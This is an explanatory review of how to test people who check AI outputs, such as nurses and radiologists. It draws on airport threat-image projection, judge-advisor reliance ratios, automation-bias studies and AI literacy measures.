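People may also stop looking sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review of research on airport screeners, reports that searchers look directly at fewer objects in each image when targets are rare. The equivalent for someone reading a patient summary is presumably skimming the medication list.

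Feedback can make the problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. They argue that, when targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect no target. But smaller studies reported larger shifts, which may be a sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible effects came with enough data to include.

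These results also may not fully apply to checking text, since people in the experiments looked for shapes, weapons or tumours in pictures. In some classification experiments, where people sorted items one at a time and never heard whether they were right, the shift went the other way. As one category became rarer, people began to include doubtful cases in it. A reviewer who checks an excellent model's summaries and gets no feedback might therefore start to reject them over minor points of wording. Both results are reasons for the test to measure the criterion under working conditions.

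An examination in which half of the outputs are wrong can give a fair estimate of *d*′, but the reviewer's hit rate will probably be higher than in ordinary work. Matching the error rate of ordinary work isn't very practical in an examination, because if 2% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer would have to read 5,000 of them to see 100 errors. Planting errors in the reviewer's daily work avoids this problem.

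### How to plant errors

For decades, airports have tested screeners by inserting stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-ray images of passengers' real bags, a method called threat image projection. The largest analysis of it, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025), covers 1,199,838 planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years.

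A tester must first choose which errors to plant. The airport drew on two libraries of about 1,000 images each, one for each type of X-ray machine. At least 60% of the images showed bombs, and the rest showed guns, knives and other items. A hospital's list might include wrong doses, omitted allergies, details from another patient's record and invented test results, in proportions that reflect how harmful and how frequent each is. If the nurse is a fallback for an automated checker, the list should concentrate on the kinds of case that would make the checker fail, which may be unfamiliar to her too.

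Someone other than the person who made the errors then has to confirm that they are errors. In the UK, the company QinetiQ manages the items used to make airports' planted images. Its *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company reviews libraries of these images for quality and consistency on behalf of the regulators. In a hospital, two pharmacists could independently confirm that a planted dose is wrong and that everything else in the summary is right. Cases thought to be free of errors need the same check. If the nurse finds a real error that the tester overlooked, the test counts it as a false alarm. If she makes only five actual false alarms, one error wrongly counted this way raises her apparent false-alarm rate by a fifth.

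The next choice is how often to plant errors. Airports typically plant fake threats in 1–4% of bags, and the airport that Buser and colleagues studied did so in 2.9%. At that rate, a nurse who checks 300 summaries per shift would see about nine planted errors. A higher rate gives a score sooner, but it makes errors seem more common than they are, which changes how the nurse works.

The tester must also decide how much to tell people. The airport's screeners knew that it was monitoring them with planted images, but not which bags contained one. This seems a reasonable compromise, since staff who discover a secret test may well feel tricked. An announced examination on a fixed date gives different results, because people search differently when they know someone is watching. According to *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search*, they try to avoid mistakes,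 and this changes how much evidence they need before they report something. An examination therefore shows what a reviewer can do when she tries, while unmarked plants are closer to showing what she normally does. If a manager finds that the nurse catches 85% of errors in an examination but 40% in her daily work, sending her on a course is unlikely to help much, because she already has the skill.

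Last, the planted error must never reach a patient. When an airport screener suspects something, she presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it had planted an image. If it had, she inspects the same bag again without the planted item, because the bag may also contain a real weapon. If it hadn't, staff search the bag. A planted gun poses little danger because it exists only on a screen. A planted dose looks like any other dose, so a hospital would need software that holds back every planted summary, replaces it with the correct version whether or not the nurse caught the error, and records the swap.

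Buser and colleagues warn that immediate feedback of this kind may mislead screeners who meet threats only as planted images. Once the system shows that nothing was planted, they may assume that the bag is safe. A nurse who flags a strange dose and reads "not a test item" could likewise assume that the dose is safe, so the message should tell her that her query has gone to a pharmacist.

### What the airport scores are worth

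Buser and colleagues measured reliability by splitting each screener's planted images into two halves and correlating the two hit rates. They found that reliability grew with the number of images as a standard formula predicts. Under that formula, if a test has reliability *r*, a test *k* times as long has reliability *kr*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

In the first half-year, a screener had to see 93 planted images for their score to reach a reliability of 0.7, a common minimum for a rough first indication. A reliability of 0.8, which the researchers recommend as a minimum when a score has consequences for the person, took 159 images, and 0.9 took 357. By the last half-year, the number of images needed had roughly doubled, to 189, 324 and 728. No screener saw 728 images in those six months. At nine planted errors per shift, the nurse would need 18 to 36 shifts to reach a reliability of 0.8.

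The numbers rose because the screeners had become too similar. Their average hit rate climbed above 90%, and when nearly everyone scores close to the maximum, the remaining differences are largely chance. Reliability measures how consistently a test ranks people, so even an excellent test will have low reliability at a hospital with three equally good nurses. The margin of error of a nurse's own score matters more for judging whether she meets a fixed standard.

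A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check, Buser and colleagues compared planted-image scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people working for the airport tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the items. A screener whose planted-image hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, for example a chance of about 85% rather than 79%.

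That is decent evidence that planted images measure something real, but the relationship is only moderate. An earlier study that Buser and colleagues cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one data set and none in another. The hit rate was also higher for planted images than in covert tests, so a score of 90% on planted images doesn't mean that a screener would find 90% of real weapons. Rates at other airports can be very different. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates of up to 95% among baggage screeners, which is a good reason not to borrow another organisation's figures.

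The biggest gap in the airport's data is the lack of false-alarm rates. The system counted only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, including many rejected for harmless reasons such as a bottle over 100 ml. *d*′ can't be calculated without a false-alarm rate, so a screener like reviewer B, who stops nearly half of all innocent bags, would look better than one like A. Hospitals could easily avoid this problem by having a pharmacist recheck the few summaries the nurse rejects each shift and count the false alarms.

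### Do planted errors measure the right thing?

A common complaint, including among screeners, is that planted items look fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images from an airport. The screeners judged that 24% of the images had visible flaws, 26% showed an unrealistic scene, and 34% had at least one of these problems. A planted object could seem to float or pass through the heel of a shoe. One type of unrealistic scene showed a gun on top of a purse too small to hold it.

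This can inflate scores, and it could also teach screeners to look for flaws in the image instead of weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues argue that the method still serves its purpose because two-thirds of the images looked realistic. The covert tests are stronger evidence for the method, because scores that reflected only an ability to spot fakes should not have predicted who found real items.

People who check AI outputs may be easier to test realistically than airport screeners, because language models often make real mistakes, while real bombs hardly ever turn up at airports. A hospital that uses a language model to write summaries can put last month's faulty ones back into the checkers' queue with the names changed. But someone had to notice those mistakes first, so the test will include few of the subtle errors that everybody has missed, unless the hospital also pays an expert to review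 a sample of approved summaries.

Reviewers may also learn to recognise particular planted items. The rise in hit rates at the airport could be a sign of this. A screener who worked there for all four years would have seen about 2,700 planted images, including the same objects several times, since the libraries showed each object from four angles. Training and experience could equally explain the rise, and Buser and colleagues say their data can't separate these causes. The airport was already replacing at least 10% of its images every year, but Buser and colleagues advise replacing more, starting with the easiest, once the average hit rate approaches 90%. A hospital should do the same with its planted errors, and could compare hit rates on new and old ones. If a nurse catches 90% of the old ones and 60% of the new ones, 60% is the better estimate of the nurse's skill.

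I find the third complaint, that a score covers only the kinds of error that someone thought to plant, the hardest to answer.

In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a rare T or O among similar-looking letters, and in some blocks the researchers planted extra targets. When every planted target was the same letter, the students got better at finding that letter but not the other.

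A follow-up with an eye tracker suggests why. Four-fifths of the planted targets were one letter and one-fifth were the other. Planting targets raised detection of real ones from 68.0% to 75.6%, but people began each search by looking at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. If a hospital plants mainly wrong doses, the nurse may learn to check the numbers first. Her score and her real skill at catching wrong doses will rise, but she will be as likely as before to overlook a missing allergy.

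The experiments also show that planting errors changes the performance it measures. Becker and colleagues attribute the improvement to targets seeming more common. In their first experiment, planting raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%, so the effect at an airport's 2.9% may be much smaller. Still, a hospital that plants errors all year measures how its nurses perform in their normal working conditions, while one that plants them for one week a year learns only how they perform in that week.

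Reporting a separate hit rate for each kind of error helps. In the airport's covert tests, the odds of finding a knife were about half the odds of finding a gun, and an overall score based mostly on bombs would hide this difference. The separate rates are less precise, though, because dividing 100 planted errors among five kinds leaves only 20 of each.

No breakdown can cover a kind of error that nobody planted. Airports partly fill this gap with covert tests, because these use real objects and also test the searches staff do by hand. A hospital could ask a doctor from another department, who has never seen the list of planted errors, to add a few errors of her own to the queue each month. There would be too few to score individual nurses, but if the whole team kept missing them, the manager would know his list was incomplete.

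## How can a test tell justified reliance from over-reliance?

A planted error can show that an overseer approved a wrong output, but not why. Suppose an AI tool reports no bleeding on a head scan, the radiologist agrees, and both are wrong. If she had spotted the bleed and then changed her mind because of the tool, she over-relied on it. If she never saw the bleed, she would probably have missed it without the tool, and she needs practice at reading scans rather than a warning about trusting AI too much. To find out which happened, a tester has to know what she thought before she saw the AI's answer.

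### Answering twice

Researchers who study how people take advice have a standard procedure for this, the judge-advisor system. A person answers a question, sees an adviser's answer, and then answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, applied the procedure to AI and defined two ratios:

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
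- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

Suppose Dr Ames, a radiologist, takes a test of 150 scans, and her first answer matches the AI's on 100 of them. On another 30, she is wrong and the AI is right. She switches to the AI's answer on 24 of these, so her AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80. On the remaining 20, she is right and the AI is wrong. She keeps her answer on 8 of these, so her self-reliance is 8/20, or 0.40. She makes good use of the AI's help, but she gives up 12 of the 20 right answers that it contradicts.

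A test-taker who accepts 80% of the AI's right advice and 60% of its wrong advice isn't following it blindly. She rejects 40% of the wrong advice, and adding that to the 80% of right advice she accepts gives 1.2. The sum would be exactly 1 if she accepted right and wrong advice equally often, so she can tell them apart to some extent.

The same sum casts doubt on how Schemmer and colleagues read their own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews. When the AI gave no explanations, AI reliance was 0.30 and self-reliance 0.72. Schemmer and colleagues took the 0.72 as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But the ratios add up to only 1.02, which means that participants rarely switched, and did so about as often after right advice (30%) as after wrong advice (28%). When the AI highlighted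 the words behind its verdict, the figures were 39% and 31%, which is a little better.

Each participant saw only 16 reviews, which left about four cases for each ratio, enough for group averages but too few to judge one person. Even Dr Ames's 8 out of 20 is compatible with a long-run rate from about 0.19 to 0.64. A tester also can't fix the number of usable cases in advance, because it depends on how often the candidate's first answer is right. An excellent radiologist's first answer may hardly ever be wrong when the AI is right, and her AI reliance ratio will then be calculated from only a handful of scans.

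Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement she relied on. This is sensible for measuring reliance, but it also excludes the errors that she and the AI share, which harm patients just as much. The tester therefore also needs her hit rate on all of the AI's errors, and *d*′ if the test is meant to measure how well she detects them.

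What counts as a good score depends on what the hospital wants from the person being tested. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate if the person with the AI does better than either alone. Dr Ames meets that standard, because on the 50 disputed scans her first answers were right 20 times, the AI's 30 times and her final answers 32 times. A hospital that wants better diagnoses should be content with this. If the hospital employs her mainly to stop the AI's mistakes, her self-reliance of 0.40 is poor, and the hospital should set a separate minimum for that ratio.

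Researchers use different names for the same reliance outcomes, so a tester should report the counts behind any label. For example, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a 2026 review of reliance measures, lists two names from different schemes for cases where someone is wrong and then accepts correct advice: "correct AI reliance" and "beneficial over-reliance". The review also finds little research on whether the measures are valid across different kinds of work.

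### What an override rate hides

Many organisations already have a simpler figure, the override rate, which is the share of the AI's answers that a person rejects. They can get it from the system's logs without running a test. Suppose two colleagues of Dr Ames take the same test, and each also disagrees with the AI at first on 50 scans, 30 of which the AI got right.

| | Dr Ames | Dr Boyd | Dr Cole |
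|---|---|---|---|
| Switched when the AI was right (of 30) | 24 | 30 | 18 |
| Held firm when the AI was wrong (of 20) | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| Relative AI reliance | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Relative self-reliance | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Times she overrode the AI | 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Disputed scans right in the end | 32 | 44 | 20 |

All three each overrode the AI 14 times and agreed with it on 91% of the 150 scans. Yet Dr Boyd is excellent, while Dr Cole accepted wrong advice more often than right advice and was no more accurate after seeing the advice than before.

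A manager who knows the AI's error rate can still use a low override rate as a warning sign of over-reliance. If the AI is wrong 3% of the time and a reviewer overrides it 1% of the time, she catches at most a third of its errors, even if every override is justified. A high override rate doesn't show that she is catching the errors, because she may be overriding correct outputs.

Scores that merge the two ratios can mislead in a similar way. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the format of the advice. But the explanations made no measurable difference to how often people overrode wrong advice (40.0% of the time without explanations, 37.7% with them). The researchers therefore caution against taking the gain as evidence that explanations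 help people tell right advice from wrong. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reported both ratios and found that explanations containing examples raised AI reliance compared with explanations based on features, but that people who saw examples had lower self-reliance.

Someone who correctly switches to the AI's answer may have used no skill. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents read mammograms, reassessed them with AI output and gave reasons for any change. The reasons for changing a classification were fairly evenly split between having overlooked a finding that the AI highlighted, trusting the AI more than their own first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. A resident who looks again and sees the finding has checked the advice, but one who simply defers also raises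 their AI reliance if the AI happens to be right. A test can ask for a reason after each switch with little extra effort.

### Does expertise protect against wrong advice?

In the best-known experiment on this question, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. They assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps decide what care the patient gets next. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but the researchers deliberately made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

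| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI's suggestion was wrong, they were more than twice as likely as the inexperienced group to assess the mammogram correctly, but they still got most of those mammograms wrong.

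These numbers aren't enough to calculate anyone's self-reliance, because the radiologists never classified a mammogram without a suggestion. An inexperienced radiologist who would have classified 80% of the 12 mammograms correctly by herself kept at most a quarter of her right answers, but one who would have managed only 40% may have kept half. The experts' better reading could therefore explain part of the gap between the groups, even if they hold to their own judgments no more firmly than the inexperienced radiologists do.

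The design was artificial in other ways. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured responses to supposed AI advice rather than to a tool in use. Wrong suggestions made up 30% of the main set, which followed ten correct suggestions that served to make the system look credible. The result is good evidence that experienced specialists can be swayed, but a poor estimate of how often this happens in a clinic.

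A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, did include readings without AI. Nine readers examined scans of blood vessels in the brain with and without AI markings, some of which pointed to aneurysms that weren't there. For the scans with these false markings, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced ones. Each group's figures seem to come from just three people reading ten scans, which is too little data to conclude that very experienced readers are fully protected from over-reliance.

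Other evidence on seniority is mixed. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, cites research in which junior trainees and non-specialists agreed more often with wrong AI outputs. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes a chest X-ray experiment in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. There is still little evidence on seniority for language models. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 physicians diagnosed cases before and after consulting a model. The benefit did not differ significantly between intermediate and senior physicians, but the study may have been too small to detect a difference, and it included no junior physicians.

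Experience probably helps, mostly because experts have more knowledge they can use to contradict the AI, but it is too unreliable to replace a test. Comparing the self-reliance of experts and novices also needs care, because each person's ratio covers only the cases she got right at first. For a novice, these are mostly easy scans, where she is sure of herself, while an expert's include difficult ones, where she has more reason to doubt her reading. The expert's self-reliance could therefore be lower even though she is the better overseer. Comparing the two on scans that both got right at first would avoid this problem.

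A professional's ratios can also change within a single session. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) gave doctors 30 diagnostic problems each, using the judge-advisor procedure and a simulated AI. After each problem, the doctors learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. A doctor whose test begins with three good suggestions may therefore look more gullible than one whose test begins with three bad ones, so all candidates should see the AI's errors in the same order. Trust ratings can't replace the record of switches, because people's reported reliance on an AI only partly predicts their actual reliance (the correlation was 0.43 in *Enhancing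 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026)).

Rejecting an AI's false alarm may also be easier than finding something the AI missed. A newer mammography study by Taib and colleagues tracked radiologists' eye movements. According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologists handled false alarms well, but a wrong all-clear from the AI could lead them to search the image less. For example, a radiologist with an overall self-reliance of 0.70 might score 0.90 on false alarms and 0.50 on missed findings. The score for missed findings matters more if her job is to catch missed cancers, so the test should report the two separately.

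*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in ordinary practice in which a language model prepared material for physicians before consultations. An analysis of the physicians' notes did not reliably distinguish those written with this help from those written without it, which the researchers take as evidence that physicians weren't copying the model. But if the model mostly wrote what the physicians would have written anyway, copying would be hard to detect. The result also doesn't show what physicians did when the model was wrong.

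### Does asking for a first answer change the second?

Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the judge-advisor procedure. Someone who has already worked through a case alone is mentally prepared when the advice arrives, and may stick to her first answer. They suspect that this lowered reliance on the AI in their own experiment, and cite earlier research in which deciding first may have reduced over-reliance. If Dr Ames normally sees the AI's answer together with the scan, a test that requires her to answer first will probably make her look less reliant on the AI than she is at work.

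The size of the effect is unclear. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some had to answer before they saw an AI's prediction, while others saw it immediately, and there was no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) re-analysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and found that the best achievable results differed between the groups, which makes the original comparison less convincing.

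A tester could measure the effect by asking for a first answer on a random half of the cases. If Dr Ames ends up wrong on 30% of the AI's errors when she answers first and on 50% when she doesn't, the procedure is making her more careful. The 50% is the better guide to her normal work. Schemmer and colleagues suggest avoiding the problem by predicting each first answer from how people judge similar cases without AI. That works for averages but is a weak basis for judging one person.

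An organisation can sometimes reuse decisions it has already made. Duolingo runs an online English test in which AI flags possible cheating and human proctors review the recordings. In *When Machines Mislead*, Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025) took sessions that had passed review with no sign of misconduct and added fake AI alerts for copying text from another source. The proctors didn't know about the experiment, and the test-takers kept their certified scores. The earlier clean verdict serves as the first answer, although a different proctor may have given it.

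Proctors rejected 50% of the fake alerts. Duolingo then revised its guidelines to tell proctors not to uphold an alert unless the video showed suspicious behaviour, and in a second experiment they rejected 71%. They also rejected more of the alerts that the AI had really raised, 13% compared with 9% before. Belzak and colleagues admit that nobody knows whether these additional rejections were mistakes, because nobody had established which of these test-takers had cheated.

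The proctors' scepticism also benefited some test-takers much more than others, which the averages did not show. In the first experiment, proctors rejected 68% of fake alerts about Western test-takers but only 18% of those about Chinese test-takers. The groups were small, with 25 and 28 sessions, and the gap narrowed under the new guidelines, when the rejection rates were 87% and 71%. Still, a test that uses only one kind of case could miss a difference like this.

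When the AI's output is long, it is impractical to have people write a full answer of their own before they see it. A nurse who checks AI summaries, for example, would have to write every summary herself first. A tester can instead ask her a narrower question, such as which dose the patient's chart supports, and then show her an AI summary that gives a different dose. Both ratios also require a known right answer. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal or moral advice may not have one. The same may be true of a dispute between two defensible treatment plans.

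### When is following wrong advice reasonable?

Suppose Dr Ames cannot tell which of the 50 disputed scans the AI got right, and knows only that it is right in 60% of such disagreements. Her best policy is to follow it every time, which makes her right on 30 scans instead of the 20 she would get right by always keeping her own answer. Her self-reliance score would then be zero, the worst possible, even though she had made the best use of what she knew. Schemmer and colleagues accept this point for errors that follow no recognisable pattern.

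Guo and colleagues build their alternative on this idea. They define a person's reliance level as the probability that she follows the AI when the two disagree:

*γ* = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her first answer)

Under this definition, a person over-relies if her reliance level, *γ*, is higher than that of an ideally rational decision-maker who has the same information and chooses between the same two answers. She under-relies if it is lower. Accepting a single wrong answer no longer counts as over-reliance in itself.

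A person can have exactly the right reliance level and still follow the AI on the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues therefore split her losses into two parts, using four scores:

- *R*₀ is the score from always following whichever of the two, person or AI, is better on average.
- *R* is the score of the ideal decision-maker.
- *Rᵐ* is the best score possible for someone who follows the AI as often as this person does.
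- *B* is the person's actual score.

Reliance loss, (*R* − *Rᵐ*)/(*R* − *R*₀), measures the loss from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss, (*Rᵐ* − *B*)/(*R* − *R*₀), measures the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose that 30 of Dr Ames's disputed scans are sharp and the AI is right on 26 of them, while 20 are blurred and she is right on 16. Always following the AI gives 30 right answers. The ideal policy is to follow it on sharp scans and overrule it on blurred ones, which gives 42, or 12 more. Dr Ames followed the AI on 36 scans, six more than the ideal. Someone who followed it that often but chose the scans well would average 38.4 right answers, and she got 32. Her reliance loss is 3.6/12, or 0.30, and her discrimination loss is 6.4/12, or 0.53. Telling her to trust the AI less would address only the smaller loss, so she would gain more from learning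 that it does badly on blurred scans.

Bansal and colleagues had people answer law school admission test questions with AI help, and suspected that the AI's explanations had failed to improve results because they led people to over-rely on it. Guo and colleagues applied the distinction to this experiment and found that participants did follow the AI too often, but that this hurt their results very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

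A re-analysis of Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews showed that the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by considering their opinions. A proficiency test built from such cases would reward people for always agreeing with the AI. A useful test needs enough cases in which a competent overseer has good grounds to overrule the AI.

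The weak point of this method is the ideal decision-maker, because when every case is unique, nobody can directly observe how often the AI would be right on cases just like it. Guo and colleagues mainly used a benchmark that in effect uses the actual outcome of each case, and checked their conclusions with one that groups similar cases. If the benchmark used the outcomes of all 50 of Dr Ames's disputed scans, the method would attribute 12 of her wrong answers to poor discrimination, not 6.4. She could have avoided some of those only by guessing well. For a test with consequences, experts would have to agree beforehand on which clues a competent radiologist should use, and the tester would need enough scans of each kind to know how often the AI is right on them. The method also still depends on a first answer, or a good estimate of one.

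## Can questionnaires and knowledge tests show that someone is a competent overseer?

Testing with planted errors takes a long time to produce a reliable score, and somebody has to write and check every error. The hospital manager could avoid this work by giving the nurse a questionnaire or knowledge test instead. Researchers have developed many measures of AI literacy, meaning the ability to understand AI, use it and judge its output critically.

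Some of these instruments record people's opinions of themselves or the system, while others record what people know or can do. In the table below, the self-rating comes from Markus, Carolus and Wienrich's *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (2025), the knowledge question from *GLAT* (Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues, 2024) and the performance task from *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (Lau, Low and colleagues, 2025). The trust statement is invented.

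| Instrument | Sample item | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | Rate your knowledge of AI from 1 (poor) to 5 (very good) | She thinks she knows a lot |
| Trust scale | How far do you agree that this system is dependable? | She thinks well of the system |
| Knowledge test | An AI tool has summarised a research paper. What is your next step? (One of four options is to check the paper itself) | She knows what a careful user would do |
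| Performance task | A chatbot makes a claim, sometimes with a link to a source. Is the claim correct or incorrect, or are you unsure? | She can tell true claims from false ones under the conditions of the task |

The knowledge question describes the nurse's daily work almost exactly. In a pilot, 72% of 200 students answered it correctly. But ticking "check the paper" takes a second, while checking a real summary takes minutes, and a nurse who knows the right answer may still skip the check when 40 summaries are waiting. Only the performance task requires her to find out whether something is wrong.

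### Do people who rate themselves highly know more?

*Beyond AI Literacy* (Verí, 2026) reviewed 24 publications on measures of AI literacy, oversight and reliance. It also pooled three studies in which the same people rated their own AI literacy and took an objective test. The correlations between self-ratings and test scores were 0.21 among 120 people, 0.04 among 514 and 0.05 among 2,131. The pooled correlation was 0.055 (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.156).

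Suppose the manager picks only people whose self-ratings are above the median. If both scores follow bell curves and correlate at 0.055, about 52% of them will also score above the median on the test, compared with 50% if he picked at random. Even at the upper end of the interval, the figure would be only 55%.

The estimate is uncertain, even though it is reported to three decimal places. All three studies came from one research programme, surveyed German-speaking adults and used versions of the same self-rating questionnaire. The largest, which carries 77% of the weight, reports a p-value of 0.11 for its correlation, but with all 2,131 participants the p-value should be about 0.02. Nobody has resolved this discrepancy. Without that study, the pooled correlation is 0.107 and the interval runs from −0.75 to 0.83, which is too wide to rule out a strong correlation in either direction. Verí's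 review is also a single-author preprint, and Verí had not finished extracting data from some other studies, including a comparison among professionals.

Still, another team's results offer some support. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *How to Assess AI Literacy*, compared four kinds of self-rating with three kinds of test score among 288 teachers. Verí reproduces the 12 correlations, which range from 0.07 to 0.24. Some teachers overestimated themselves, some underestimated themselves and some were about right, so a manager can't correct the self-ratings by subtracting the same amount from everyone's.

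Unreliable instruments can also make a correlation look too small, and Verí's figures don't correct for this. But in the study of 514 people, the correction would only raise the correlation from 0.04 to about 0.05. A more plausible explanation is that the ratings reflect a practical skill that multiple-choice questions miss. If so, self-ratings should predict how well people work with AI, but the little evidence available suggests they don't. When Jin and colleagues had 83 students interpret charts with a chatbot's help, students who rated themselves as more skilled with ChatGPT did no better.

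### Do people notice how well they work with AI?

The best-known evidence that people misjudge their own work with AI comes from *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut completion time by 24%, and even afterwards they believed that it had sped them up.

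METR no longer treats the slowdown as a guide to current tools. In a follow-up with 57 developers, METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR considers these estimates unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30–50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason.

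The follow-up doesn't overturn the 2025 trial's separate finding that developers overestimated the effect of AI, by 40 percentage points on average. In a later survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR warned against taking such answers at face value, partly because of the overestimates in the trial. Seven respondents gave especially high estimates of how much more valuable AI had made their work. METR could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew about the earlier finding.

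The 40-point figure comes from 16 developers using old tools, in the only study METR knows of that collected both measurements and self-reports from the same people. Speed also isn't the same as skill in oversight, but it is easier to judge, because a developer can look at a clock, while the nurse rarely hears about the errors she missed. If people misjudge even their own speed, there is little reason to expect them to know their hit rates. The manager could easily check this by asking the nurse to estimate her hit rate before he shows her the results from the planted errors.

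### Why a trust score is not a competence score

The right answer to a question about trust depends on the system, so a tester can't mark it without first measuring the system's error rate. Suppose a nurse rates the hospital's model 6 out of 7 for dependability. That rating may be reasonable if the model gets 1% of summaries wrong, but at 10% the nurse over-trusts it. The nurse's ability to spot a wrong dose is the same in either case.

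Trust scales are still useful for studying trust. Verí describes work by McGrath and colleagues on a 12-item trust scale and a three-item version. Ratings on both changed when the researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short version predicted whether people intended to rely on the system. The scale is therefore a reasonable way to find out whether a new interface makes staff more trusting, but it doesn't show whether their trust is justified.

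Low trust isn't necessarily a fault either. In another study that Verí describes, Klein-Avraham and colleagues tested 800 internet users in Israel and found that those who knew more about interpreting AI-generated information tended to trust generative AI less. An employer who selected for trust would therefore turn away some of the best-informed applicants.

A trust scale is more informative about the nurse if she fills it in twice, once after working with an accurate model and once after working with a faulty one. If her rating falls, she has probably noticed the difference. But noticing it doesn't make patients any safer if she goes on approving the same share of summaries.

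### What the better tests contain and predict

Markus and colleagues developed the AI Competency Objective Scale (AICOS), which has 51 multiple-choice questions on understanding, applying, creating and detecting AI, as well as ethics and generative AI. In a sample of 514 adults, scores correlated at 0.58 with 12 questions from two established tests and at 0.42 with a short technical quiz. These correlations show that people who know some things about AI tend to know others, but not that they catch mistakes made by AI. Markus and colleagues caution that knowledge often correlates only weakly with behaviour.

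An employer who used AICOS to choose overseers might pick the wrong people. Participants who worked in health and care averaged 26.8 points, compared with 32.4 for those in science and research. But a nurse's knowledge of drug doses presumably matters more for checking patient summaries than a 5.6-point difference in score.

There is slightly better evidence for the Generative AI Literacy Assessment Test (GLAT), a 20-question test for university students. In Jin and colleagues' chart-reading experiment, 83 students with healthcare backgrounds interpreted charts alone, then interpreted charts of new data with a chatbot. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on the GLAT did 0.22 standard deviations better with the chatbot, after controlling for their unaided results and general chart-reading ability. Chart-reading ability was a stronger predictor (0.32), which again suggests that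 overseers need to know the subject. The experiment also measured whether students gave right answers rather than whether they could detect wrong ones.

The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale comes closest to oversight, even though it is a self-report questionnaire. Its 13 items cover whether people verify AI output, want to understand how AI works and reflect on the consequences of using it. Lau and colleagues compared the scores of 191 people with their results on the fact-checking task from the table. Each person judged 12 chatbot statements, six true and six false. Half of the statements had a relevant link, and the rest had an irrelevant link, a broken link or no link.

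People who scored one point higher on the questionnaire judged, on average, about 7 percentage points more of the statements correctly, but scores explained only 6% of the variation in accuracy, a correlation of about 0.25. If an employer passed everyone in the top half of the questionnaire, about 58% of them would also be in the top half at fact-checking.

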